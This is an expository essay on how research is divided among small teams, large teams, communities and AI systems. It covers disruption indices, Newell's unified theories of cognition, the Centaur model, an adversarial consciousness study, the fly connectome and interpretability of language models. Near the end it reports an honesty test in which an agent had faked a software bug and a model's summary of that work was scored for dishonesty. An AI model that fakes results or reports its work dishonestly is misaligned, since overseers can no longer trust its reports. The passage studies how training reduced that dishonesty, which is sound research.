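Large teams may also do a different kind of work from small ones. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 and measured how far each one displaced the work it was based on. Later authors who cite a paper without its sources treat it as a fresh start, while those who cite it with its sources treat it as a further step. The index is the number of later papers that do the first minus the number that do the second, divided by the total number of later papers, including those that cite only the sources. If six papers cite a paper without its sources, two cite it with them and two cite only the sources, it scores (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4.

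Wu, Wang and Evans found that disruption scores fell, on average, as teams grew. They concluded that science needs small teams to open up new directions and large ones to develop them. AI's recent history seems to fit. Three people built the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, eight wrote the Transformer paper, and hundreds or thousands have since worked on making Transformers larger and more useful.

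Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, question the index because papers now cite many more sources than they used to. The more sources a paper cites, the more likely it is that later papers citing it will also cite one of those sources, which lowers its score even if it is just as original. When they adjusted for this, they found that team size made very little difference, and that above about eight authors, scores rose with team size instead of falling.

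If they are right, the index gives little reason to expect new ideas to come from small teams in particular. The examples from AI don't settle the matter either, because people remember only the few small teams, out of thousands, that changed the field. These examples do show that a handful of people can supply an idea that thousands later depend on. However, those eight authors worked at Google, used its computers, and built on decades of other people's research.

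### AI systems as researchers

AI systems can also do some of the research. According to Fazelpour and colleagues, scientists now use them at every stage, from reviewing the literature to designing experiments, and link several AI agents to automate ever larger parts of a project with little human help. If most of these agents run on the same few language models, adding thousands of them could give a field very few extra ideas.

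Whether AI scientists systematically favour certain kinds of ideas is an open question, according to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. One remedy it mentions is to steer rewards and resources towards research outside the consensus. This would spread AI agents across different approaches, as ambition does with the chemists in Kitcher's model.

Heidari and Mohseni argue that people should keep leading research even if AI becomes better at every research task. They propose two conditions for handing a task to AI. The scientific community must keep the ability and skills to explain, defend and contest the results, and accountable people must still decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. A laboratory could meet the second condition while gradually failing the first if its researchers still chose the goals but no longer had enough practice to spot a badly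 run experiment.

People usually get that practice early in their careers. Hao and colleagues found that junior scientists mostly do technical work, such as running experiments and analysing data, and take on more of the planning as they gain experience. They also found that teams using AI averaged 1.99 junior members, compared with 2.89 in other teams. This doesn't prove that AI replaced anybody, but if AI takes over the technical work, fewer newcomers will learn enough to reject a bad result.

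## Division of labour in cognitive science

Unlike AI researchers, who can at least compare their programs by score, psychologists who study different parts of the mind have no common score. Allen Newell, a psychologist and a founder of AI, feared that their results would never fit together. He wrote *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972) as a commentary on symposium papers by some of the experimenters he most admired. He called the papers excellent but doubted that thirty more years of such work would add up to a science of the mind.

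### Why good experiments may not add up

Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, such as people's ability to see at a glance how many dots are on a card if there are only a few. He also listed 24 oppositions they were trying to settle, such as whether people have one memory store or two. Their plan resembled the game of twenty questions, in which each yes or no halves the possibilities. Twenty answers can pick out one object from about a million, and 24 could pick out one theory from nearly 17 million.

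Newell complained that psychologists never got a clear yes or no answer to their questions. In one well-known experiment, people hear a different series of items in each ear at the same time. They find it easier to report everything from one ear and then everything from the other than to report the items in pairs. Donald Broadbent attributed this to the time it takes to switch between ears. Eighteen years and hundreds of papers later, Newell found another explanation in a new issue of *Science*, based on how long people had to hold each item in memory, and he was confident that it wouldn't settle the matter either.

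He gave two main reasons for the lack of progress. The first was that people can do the same task by different methods, and averaging over those methods can mislead experimenters. Suppose ten people each learn a fact in a single jump, the first on trial one, the second on trial two, and so on. Their average score rises by ten percentage points a trial. A psychologist who sees only the average may wrongly conclude that each person learned gradually.

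Newell's other reason was that psychologists kept only a rough verdict from each study and dropped the details, so nobody could tell whether two studies really agreed. Credit-seeking researchers like Kitcher's chemists might spread out well over all 59 phenomena, but they would have little reason to combine their answers.

Newell suggested three remedies. One was to build complete models, programs that carry out the experimental task. Most psychologists instead drew flow charts, which showed the stages of a process but left much of what controls them unspecified.

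Newell also suggested that researchers analyse a single complicated task in full. He admired Donald Dansereau's thesis on how people multiply numbers such as 17 and 638 in their heads. Dansereau's model needed at least half a dozen quantities, such as the time it takes to move something into memory. He measured them in separate small experiments instead of adjusting them until the model fitted, so the results of all the experiments had to be consistent with one another. Newell proposed doing the same for chess on a much larger scale.

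The third remedy was to write one program that could take the instructions for many experiments and perform them all. Newell thought AI researchers already built on one another's programs, and gave Winograd's SHRDLU as an example of progress. The example now looks weak, because critics later found it hard to draw general lessons from SHRDLU.

### Two architectures and what they share

Newell took up the third remedy himself. According to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), he developed a general program called Soar, presented it as a unified theory of cognition, and worked on it until he died in 1992. Twenty years earlier, he had picked 1992 as the year to check whether playing twenty questions with nature had worked.

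In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell argued that psychologists already had plenty of findings and needed theories to unify them. Such a theory would describe an architecture, the fixed machinery of memories and basic operations that a person uses for every task. He wanted several groups to build rival architectures, and offered Soar as one candidate.

Soar stores its knowledge as if-then rules. At each step, the rules that fit the situation propose actions, and the program picks one. If the rules don't settle the choice, the program treats it as a new problem, works out an answer and saves the answer as another rule, so it can act immediately next time. This mechanism is meant to explain both how people reason through an unfamiliar problem and why they get faster with practice. Newell applied the same architecture to typing, logic puzzles and understanding sentences.

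Newell built Soar with two former students, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, and Laird went on to lead its development. Other groups have used Soar for purposes such as flying simulated aircraft in military exercises.

The psychologist John Anderson, a colleague of Newell's at Carnegie Mellon University, led the development of another architecture, ACT-R. It combines if-then rules with a memory for facts, in which a fact is easier to recall the more often and the more recently a person has met it. If she met it *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on hours ago, its strength in the usual version is

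*S* = 1/√*t*₁ + 1/√*t*₂ + …

Other things being equal, the time she needs to recall the fact is proportional to 1/*S*. A fact she met once, an hour ago, has a strength of 1. If she met it once, four hours ago, its strength is 0.5 and she takes twice as long to recall it. If she met it twice, four hours ago, its strength is 1. The same formula covers both forgetting and practice.

Researchers outside Anderson's laboratory have published many ACT-R models. Dario Salvucci, for example, modelled people who dial a phone while driving. He could use a theory of memory that other people had tested on quite different tasks, so he didn't need to invent one for drivers. Newell had wanted this kind of accumulation. It also combines the two sides of this report's question, since one founder shaped the theory and a community extended it.

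A modeller still has to write new rules for each task, and a good fit may be due more to her rules than to the architecture. Newell had made a similar complaint about an influential theory of memory, which needed a separate ad hoc model for every task.

In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, Anderson's collaborator on ACT-R, tried to write down what three rival architectures had in common: Soar, ACT-R and Rosenbloom's newer Sigma. They called the result a standard model of the mind, though researchers now usually call it the common model of cognition. In this model, a working memory connects perception, movement and separate long-term memories for facts and skills. The mind selects one action per cycle of about a twentieth of a second, so anything complicated takes many cycles.

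The three left out matters on which they saw no consensus, including emotion, mental imagery, people's awareness of their own thinking, and the mechanisms behind social life. They also did not settle how memory for facts differs from memory for events. These are large parts of a mind, so the common model is more like a partial outline than a unified theory. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all three architectures grew out of the tradition of if-then programs that Newell and Simon began. Agreement between groups that started from different ideas would be more convincing.

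### Whether cognitive science became one field

Cognitive science was supposed to bring together psychology, AI, linguistics, philosophy, neuroscience and anthropology. *What happened to cognitive science?* (Núñez, Allen and colleagues, 2019) examined whether it had, using four measures: author affiliations in more than 1,000 articles in the journal *Cognitive Science*; the journal's citation links to other journals in 2000, 2007 and 2014; the subjects in which cognitive science teachers had doctorates; and what cognitive science undergraduates in North America had to study.

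By publication measures, psychology had largely absorbed cognitive science. Universities did not agree on what students of the field should learn. Núñez and colleagues concluded that several disciplines had studied the mind side by side without becoming one coherent science.

Eleven commentaries followed, many of them critical. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.’s (2019) ‘What happened to cognitive science?’*, argued that these were the wrong criteria and that the field was thriving. Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, thought it was too early to announce the field's end. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* accepted the account as accurate but said the field was healthy and had taken a different path from the one its founders expected. Gentner (2019) went further in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* and defended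 the field's variety.

The finding about psychology has held up better than the pessimistic verdict. In *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science*, Abburu and Mukherjee compared keywords and authors' departments in leading journals of the two fields from 2012 to 2022 and reached the conclusion in their title. But an author's department shows little about whether her results fit with other researchers' results. A psychologist can test an idea from linguistics with a neural network and still count as a psychologist. Specialists can also combine what they know without a shared curriculum, as Boyd's mechanics did by talking to each other.

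### One model of ten million choices

A recent version of Newell's third remedy is Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues trained to predict what people do in psychological experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025).

They collected 160 experiments for which other researchers had published every participant's choices, and rewrote each one by hand as ordinary text. The experiments, mostly about learning and decision-making, cover 60,092 people and 10,681,650 choices. They then took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, kept its 70 billion parameters fixed, and trained additional parameters equal to 0.15% of that number. The training took about five days on one graphics chip.

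Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the 10% of participants whose data they had held back. In effect, it assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with about 57% for the models psychologists had designed for particular tasks and about 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur did better than the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

Centaur also did better on some experiments outside its training data. In one task, people choose between spaceships in search of treasure, and it could still predict their choices when magic carpets replaced the spaceships. When Centaur played this task, some runs mostly repeated choices that had just been rewarded, some planned ahead, and others mixed the two. People vary in the same way. A model that matched only the average person would have violated Newell's rule against averaging over methods.

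Predicting people's choices is still much less than understanding the mechanism behind them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether a match in behaviour is evidence that Centaur and people think in similar ways. It need not be, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same choices, as Braitenberg pointed out. Binz and colleagues did find that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans better than Llama's, but the advantage was small when people were reading sentences. Psychologists who used Centaur to learn why people choose as they do would also have to explain Centaur itself, which has 70 billion parameters and which they can't explain either.

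Binz and colleagues call a unified theory the next step, and give an example of how Centaur could help. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formula, which scored 181.7 on a measure where lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5, so the formula clearly left something unexplained.

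Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In each case, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the new formula scored 71.7. A person can read this formula and use it to explain a choice. Centaur's predictions helped the researchers identify which choices to examine, but they had to find the pattern themselves, and they did so for one small task out of a great many.

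### Rival theorists who agreed on the tests

Experiments on consciousness had long had the problem Newell described, because supporters of each theory tended to run the kind of experiment that favoured it. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Leading supporters of the two theories agreed in advance on the experiment, what each side expected, and what would count as failure. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data. The group calls itself the Cogitate Consortium.

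According to integrated information theory, a network of neurons is conscious to the degree that it influences itself as a whole, and the theory's supporters think this network lies mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central role in this.

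The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up symbols for between half a second and one and a half seconds, while watching for a few particular targets. The researchers recorded blood flow in the brains of 120 people and magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their brains. Three questions divided the theories:

| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
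|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read what a person sees? | Best at the back | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Type of picture in both; direction it faced almost only at the back |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture | A burst when it appears and another when it goes | Lasting activity at some sites at the back; no second burst in front |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout | Front and back, briefly | Neither, on the agreed measure |

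A computer could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using electrodes at the back of the brain, and with about 70% accuracy using prefrontal ones. But none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the two bursts that workspace theorists expected. An equipment fault was unlikely to be the cause, because the prefrontal area responded strongly when pictures appeared, and other areas responded when they disappeared.

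Integrated information theorists did better on timing, though only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain tracked how long a picture was shown. Their most serious failure was that the synchrony they predicted at the back of the brain was not found, but this result is less certain because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered most. A second measure, which the researchers had not chosen in advance, did show brief links between the front and back of the brain, as workspace theorists had expected.

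Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence. They also admitted that either side could keep its central idea and revise its view of where in the brain to look. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in SciTechDaily's *Epic Brain Showdown Reveals Surprising Origins of Human Consciousness*, thought it had always been clear that no single experiment would decide between theories with such different aims.

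The dispute began before the final paper came out. The New York Times (2025) reports that the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who has a theory of his own, reviewed the study and objected that the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that criticised the experiment and called integrated information theory pseudoscience. *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (Gomez-Marin and Seth, 2025) examined that charge and tried to draw constructive lessons from the dispute.

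Others blamed the instruments or the theories. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the main problem lies in what researchers can measure, and notes that workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, October 2026) describes a new paper by Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, two senior figures in the field, who argue that the grand theories have not proved useful enough.

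The experiment did not produce an agreed theory, but it improved on the game of twenty questions because both sides now have to explain particular failures that they had agreed beforehand would count against them. It is not yet clear whether they will change their theories or only defend them. Supporters of both theories have joined a follow-up study in monkeys and mice. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan.

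### A complete wiring diagram

Researchers can divide the work of describing a brain more easily than the work of explaining one. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, published in 2024, maps the whole brain of an adult fruit fly. The map in the 2023 preprint has about 130,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the connections between them.

To make such a map, researchers cut a brain into very thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. A computer traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Princeton University, where the project was based, counted 287 researchers in more than 76 laboratories. By the project's estimate, the correcting took about 33 person-years. One person could in theory have done that much in a career, but the volunteers and laboratories needed only a few years. The work suited a community because someone could correct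 one neuron without knowing what the rest of the brain did.

Anyone can now look up how the fly's neurons connect, but this doesn't explain how the fly decides where to go. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much scientists can learn from such data by studying a system that people already understand, an old computer chip with a few thousand transistors. They simulated the chip running three video games and applied the methods that neuroscientists use on brains. They had its complete wiring diagram and could record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

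In one test, they disabled the transistors one at a time and found that some were necessary for only one of the games. A transistor of this kind does some simple operation that one game happens to need and the others don't. It isn't dedicated to that game, though a neuroscientist might have called it a "Donkey Kong transistor". The other methods also found patterns in the data, but none revealed how the chip fetches an instruction, carries it out and moves on to the next.

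Some of these methods may work better on brains than on chips, because neurons come in many types that do different jobs, while transistors are much alike. The fly researchers also used their map to trace paths from light-sensitive cells in the eye to the neurons that carry commands for movement. These paths suggest how the fly might turn what it sees into action, and other laboratories can test this by switching off the neurons on a path and watching what the fly does.

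The chip's designers could explain it because they knew what each group of transistors was for. Neuroscientists have to work that out for the fly, and correcting more reconstructed neurons won't be enough. Somebody has to propose what a circuit does, in terms simple enough for others to check, before a community can divide up the tests.

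## Who understands trained neural networks

People who study trained neural networks also have to propose what each circuit does, but unlike neuroscientists, they can record every number the network computes, change any of them, and run the same input again. As the microprocessor study would suggest, this access is not enough to work out what the circuits do.

Many people understand how today's language models are trained, but Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that its own developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

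### How researchers trace a behaviour

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads these lists and adds to them. Attention heads move information from one token's list to another's. Blocks of simple units called neurons process each list separately.

To explain a behaviour, researchers first look for features, which are patterns in these numbers that correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. Single neurons make poor features because many respond to several unrelated things. So researchers often train a second network to re-express the activity as a much larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. They name each feature by reading texts that activate it.

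Next, they work out which features raise or lower the activity of which others, and trace a path from the input to the output. The path is only a hypothesis, since a feature can accompany a behaviour without causing it. So they switch features off, or replace them with others, and check whether the output changes as expected. Researchers call this approach mechanistic interpretability.

### How GPT-2 small picks a name

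*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced one behaviour of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. It gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The right name's score was 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 (*e*³·⁵⁶ ≈ 35).

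The model has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Wang and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research worked backwards from the output. To test whether a head affected the output directly, they ran the model on the sentence about Mary and John, but replaced what that head sent to the output with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for Mary fell sharply, the head had been supplying information about which name to choose.

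Three heads in late layers had a large effect of this kind. They gave more than half of their attention to Mary and copied whichever name they attended to, so the researchers called them name movers. Using the same technique, Wang and colleagues found four heads in earlier layers that steered the name movers away from John, the repeated name, mainly by passing on its position in the sentence. Those four relied on still earlier heads that detected the repetition. Together, the heads find the names, rule out the one that appears twice, and output the other.

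The full account covers 26 heads. When the researchers fixed the output of all the other heads at an average value, the model kept 87% of the score difference. None of the 26 was superfluous, since each made a difference of at least 1% in some combination.

In a harder test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should damage both equally. The damage was equal when they removed heads at random or a whole group at a time. But the 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, and when the researchers searched for those with the largest mismatch, they found sets for which the two scores differed by up to 3.09, most of the original 3.56.

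They had already been surprised once in this way, when switching off all three name movers reduced the score difference by only 5% because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to their account, but the later search suggests that it was still incomplete. They also left the neuron blocks running throughout and could not explain what these contributed. When they removed all the neuron blocks after the first layer, the model could not do the task.

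*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small got only 79.7% of such sentences right, compared with the earlier figure of 99.3%. The figures probably differ because the 2022 measure only compared the two names with each other. The right name received 49% of the probability on average, so a third word could sometimes be the likeliest. This points to another gap, since the circuit explains why the model ranks Mary above John but not why it might rank another word above both.

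### Tracing circuits in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced features instead of attention heads. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial Anthropic model, with tools that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed on an 18-layer model. They built a replacement for Haiku's neuron blocks from 30 million features. For each prompt, they computed how strongly each active feature promoted others, discarded the weak links, and grouped related features by hand to make a readable graph.

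Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To test the Texas step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". Swapping the state should not have produced California's capital if Haiku had only memorised a phrase about Dallas.

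They also studied a rhyming couplet in which Haiku ended the first line with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before Haiku began the second line, and changing them changed which word the line was likely to end with. The researchers found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism, so this doesn't mean the researchers can explain a quarter of what Haiku does. The published examples are the successes, and the researchers acknowledge that their tools biased the selection.

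Some of the gaps come from the replacement model. Where it fails to reproduce Haiku's activity, the graph contains "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The replacement model also reuses Haiku's attention patterns without explaining them, so a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence but not why the attention heads moved it there. Wang and colleagues had explained that step for Mary and John.

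A graph can also give the right answer while misrepresenting how the network reached it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the same kind of replacement on a toy network whose workings the researchers knew. The replacement matched the network's behaviour but turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. There were early signs of the same problem in real language models. This kind of error would leave out the Texas step rather than falsely add it, so the Sacramento result stands. But the apparent shortcut from Dallas to Austin could partly be an artefact of the replacement.

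### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a slight change in the numbers at one layer would affect the last layer, from which the model reads off its next word. For each layer ℓ they computed

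*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(last layer) / ∂*h*(layer ℓ)

where *h*(layer ℓ) is the list of numbers for one token at that layer, and *h*(last layer) is the list for the same token or a later one. They averaged over 1,000 texts to separate what the model is generally disposed to say from what happens to matter in a single text. Multiplying the activity at a layer by *J*ℓ, and then applying the model's usual last step, gives a ranked list of words.

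In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The list contained "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, though Claude wrote neither. In another, they asked Claude to think of a sport and saw "soccer" in the list before it answered. When they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", Claude answered "rugby".

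These patterns account for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activity, but they have a large effect on what Claude reports. The researchers split the representation of each concept into a part built from such patterns and a remainder. When they swapped only the first part, the new concept was among Claude's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainder.

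Claude does most routine work without verbalizable representations, the internal patterns whose content it can put into words. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited, single out an experiment in which Claude continued a Spanish passage. When researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", Claude named the language as French but kept writing in Spanish. According to Anthropic, Claude could still hold a normal conversation when researchers kept it from using these patterns, but it lost its more complex abilities.

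The lens therefore covers the part of the mechanism that is easiest for people to read, but even there it misses concepts that need more than one token, and some of its lists make no sense to anyone. It also doesn't explain how a concept gets into the list. For example, it can show "nine" and "seven" without showing how Claude squared three. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind and contributed to the commentary, classes the lens as a way to find the variables in a computation rather than the algorithm.

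### What other laboratories can check

GPT-2's parameters are public, so anyone can repeat the work on Mary and John. Outsiders can browse the graphs of Claude that Anthropic published, but they can't make new ones because Claude's parameters are private.

However, they can rebuild the methods for open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, describe several groups that rebuilt the method behind the 2025 graphs. Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion parameters, also used a Texas step, alongside a shortcut. By the time of their report, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website. But the open models were small, and their mechanisms were often less interesting than Haiku's. These results support the method, but they don't show whether Haiku plans its rhymes.

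Nanda and two researchers he supervises rebuilt the Jacobian lens for an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping one concept for another changed the model's reports only weakly. Tests with misspelt words and different languages worked, but tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks the failures could be due to mistakes in his own experiments or to the model being weaker.

They also tried questions with a hidden middle step, such as the capital of the country that makes champagne. Changing the answer directly always worked better than changing the middle step, so this test gave little evidence that Qwen used a middle step. Nanda still accepts the paper's main scientific claim, partly because of the experiments on Claude, which he cannot repeat. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer by an outside author, also reproduces a small example on an open model.

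Outsiders also shaped the research on Claude. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the global workspace theory that inspired this work. After seeing a draft, they asked whether a concept enters Claude's list all at once or gradually, because they think information enters human consciousness all at once. Anthropic ran further analyses and found that ambiguous evidence stayed ambiguous in the early layers but quickly resolved into one interpretation in later ones.

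The research community supplied the theory and the question, but only a team inside the company could answer it. Nanda hopes to use the lens on Google's Gemini, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect either. More researchers are learning the methods, but much of what is known about each leading model depends on the company that owns it.

### Explaining, predicting and repairing

Researchers do best at explaining a network's behaviour, though only behaviours they have studied. They can say why GPT-2 small chose Mary rather than John, or why Haiku chose Austin rather than Sacramento, and identify the parts of the network responsible. But Lindsey and colleagues did not have an explanation they found satisfactory for about three quarters of the prompts they tried.

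Their record on prediction is weaker. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small rules out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model rated the wrong name more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence used John, the name already repeated, the rate was only 0.4%.

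The researchers predicted the direction of the change but not its size. They admitted that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit, and that they did not fully understand what the model did with them. Gurnee and colleagues similarly cannot tell in advance whether a given task will use the patterns their lens reveals in Claude.

The best evidence on repair also comes from Gurnee and colleagues. They reasoned that if a model's silent reasoning depends on what it is ready to say, teaching it what to say when asked should change how it reasons when it isn't asked. They took ten thousand partly finished tasks, added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on thoughtful answers to it.

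They then tested the model without the question. In one test, the model had to summarise a search for software bugs in which an agent had faked a bug. Training lowered its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.07. Suppressing the patterns for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" brought the score back to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on those patterns. In a test with deceptive role-play, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, but suppressing such patterns raised it only to 0.23, so something else accounted for the rest of the improvement.

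This counts as a limited success at repair. The researchers had an idea about the mechanism, used it to design a remedy, and checked that the remedy worked largely as intended. But they trained the model again instead of finding and correcting a faulty part, and two tests of honesty cannot show whether they damaged anything else. Nanda adds that several other theories could have led researchers to the same training.

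### Whether separate explanations add up

Even a thousand good graphs would not amount to an understanding of Haiku, because each covers a single prompt, and somebody still has to compare many prompts to notice what they share. As Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues explain, a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Other researchers had found evidence that models represent numbers along a spiral and add them using a kind of trigonometry. The graphs did not show this, and instead split addition into separate entries for particular combinations of numbers, as in a look-up table.

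Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, give a deeper reason why the pieces may not fit together. They describe a language model as many mechanisms working in parallel, some more reliable than others. Several combinations of these mechanisms may be enough for the same task, with none indispensable. The backup name movers are consistent with this description.

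If Queloz and Beckmann are right, a researcher who has explained one answer cannot assume that the same mechanisms will produce the next. Boyd's mechanics had an easier job because the parts of a car don't take over each other's functions. A research community could divide the mechanisms among its members, but some would have to study which mechanisms take over from which, and when.

### How complete an account people can hope for

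Researchers disagree about how far this work can go. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise to new inputs. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable unless this conjecture holds. One reason for hope is that a network that does well on new inputs must have learned regularities, which make a shorter description possible. But that description may still be too long for a person to understand, or may need concepts that people lack. Ayonrinde has separately proposed ways to teach people such concepts.

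Others accept partial accounts. Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to be a "useful (but limited)" tool, mainly for suggesting hypotheses about odd behaviour that researchers can test by other means. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues expect to need a patchwork of models and tools at different levels, as biologists do. Lee Sharkey and colleagues wrote in a 2025 review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that the field's methods needed conceptual and practical improvements.

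Pessimists hold that some networks have no explanation short enough for people to understand. Humphreys's claim that no human or group can understand most simulations suggests this, as does Lillicrap and Kording's contrast between short training code and the network it produces. Part of this view is true but does not rule out understanding, since a person could understand how a model looks up capital cities without memorising every one it stores.

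A model would be harder for one person to understand if it relied on thousands of narrow rules. Researchers at the company Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be greater than 11. They found a feature that acts only when the first year ends in a number close to 11, and another that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. If most of a model's behaviour came from rules like these, an accurate account of it would be about as long as the list of rules.

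Researchers have found both tidy and untidy mechanisms, but they chose which behaviours to study partly because their tools worked on them. Their findings therefore cannot show which kind is more common. For now, partial accounts are the more sensible aim, because they can help with particular faults even if a complete account proves impossible.

### Explanations found by AI

A complete account would be too long for one person to read. At one minute for each of the 30 million features in the replacement for Haiku, she would need 250 years of full-time work. A community could divide this work, and researchers can also give some of it to AI systems. Language models can write descriptions of features, and Gurnee and colleagues gave their lens to an AI agent that audits other models. Nanda found that a coding agent could rebuild the lens quite well from the paper, though he strongly recommends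 checking the result.

It is hard to measure how well AI systems interpret neural networks. An agent tested on a circuit that people already know could appear to discover it when its training text had already described it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit for Mary and John, down to the numbers of individual heads, and refers to published work on it, though it wrongly attributes the original research to Anthropic.

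If an agent finds a new explanation, a person can often check it without repeating the search. She can switch off the attention heads in the explanation and see whether the output changes as predicted. She should be more careful when a model describes a network's activity in free text. Gurnee and colleagues warn that such descriptions may have no basis in the activity.

A researcher can successfully check an agent's explanation without understanding the mechanism, just as she can check an AI's proof without understanding it. She understands the mechanism if she can use the explanation herself, for instance to predict what the network will do with a sentence that neither she nor the agent has tried. The explanation then adds to human understanding by Heidari and Mohseni's definition, no matter who found it. A million correct labels that nobody reads would add nothing, so an agent would help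 people more by finding ten general mechanisms that they could learn.
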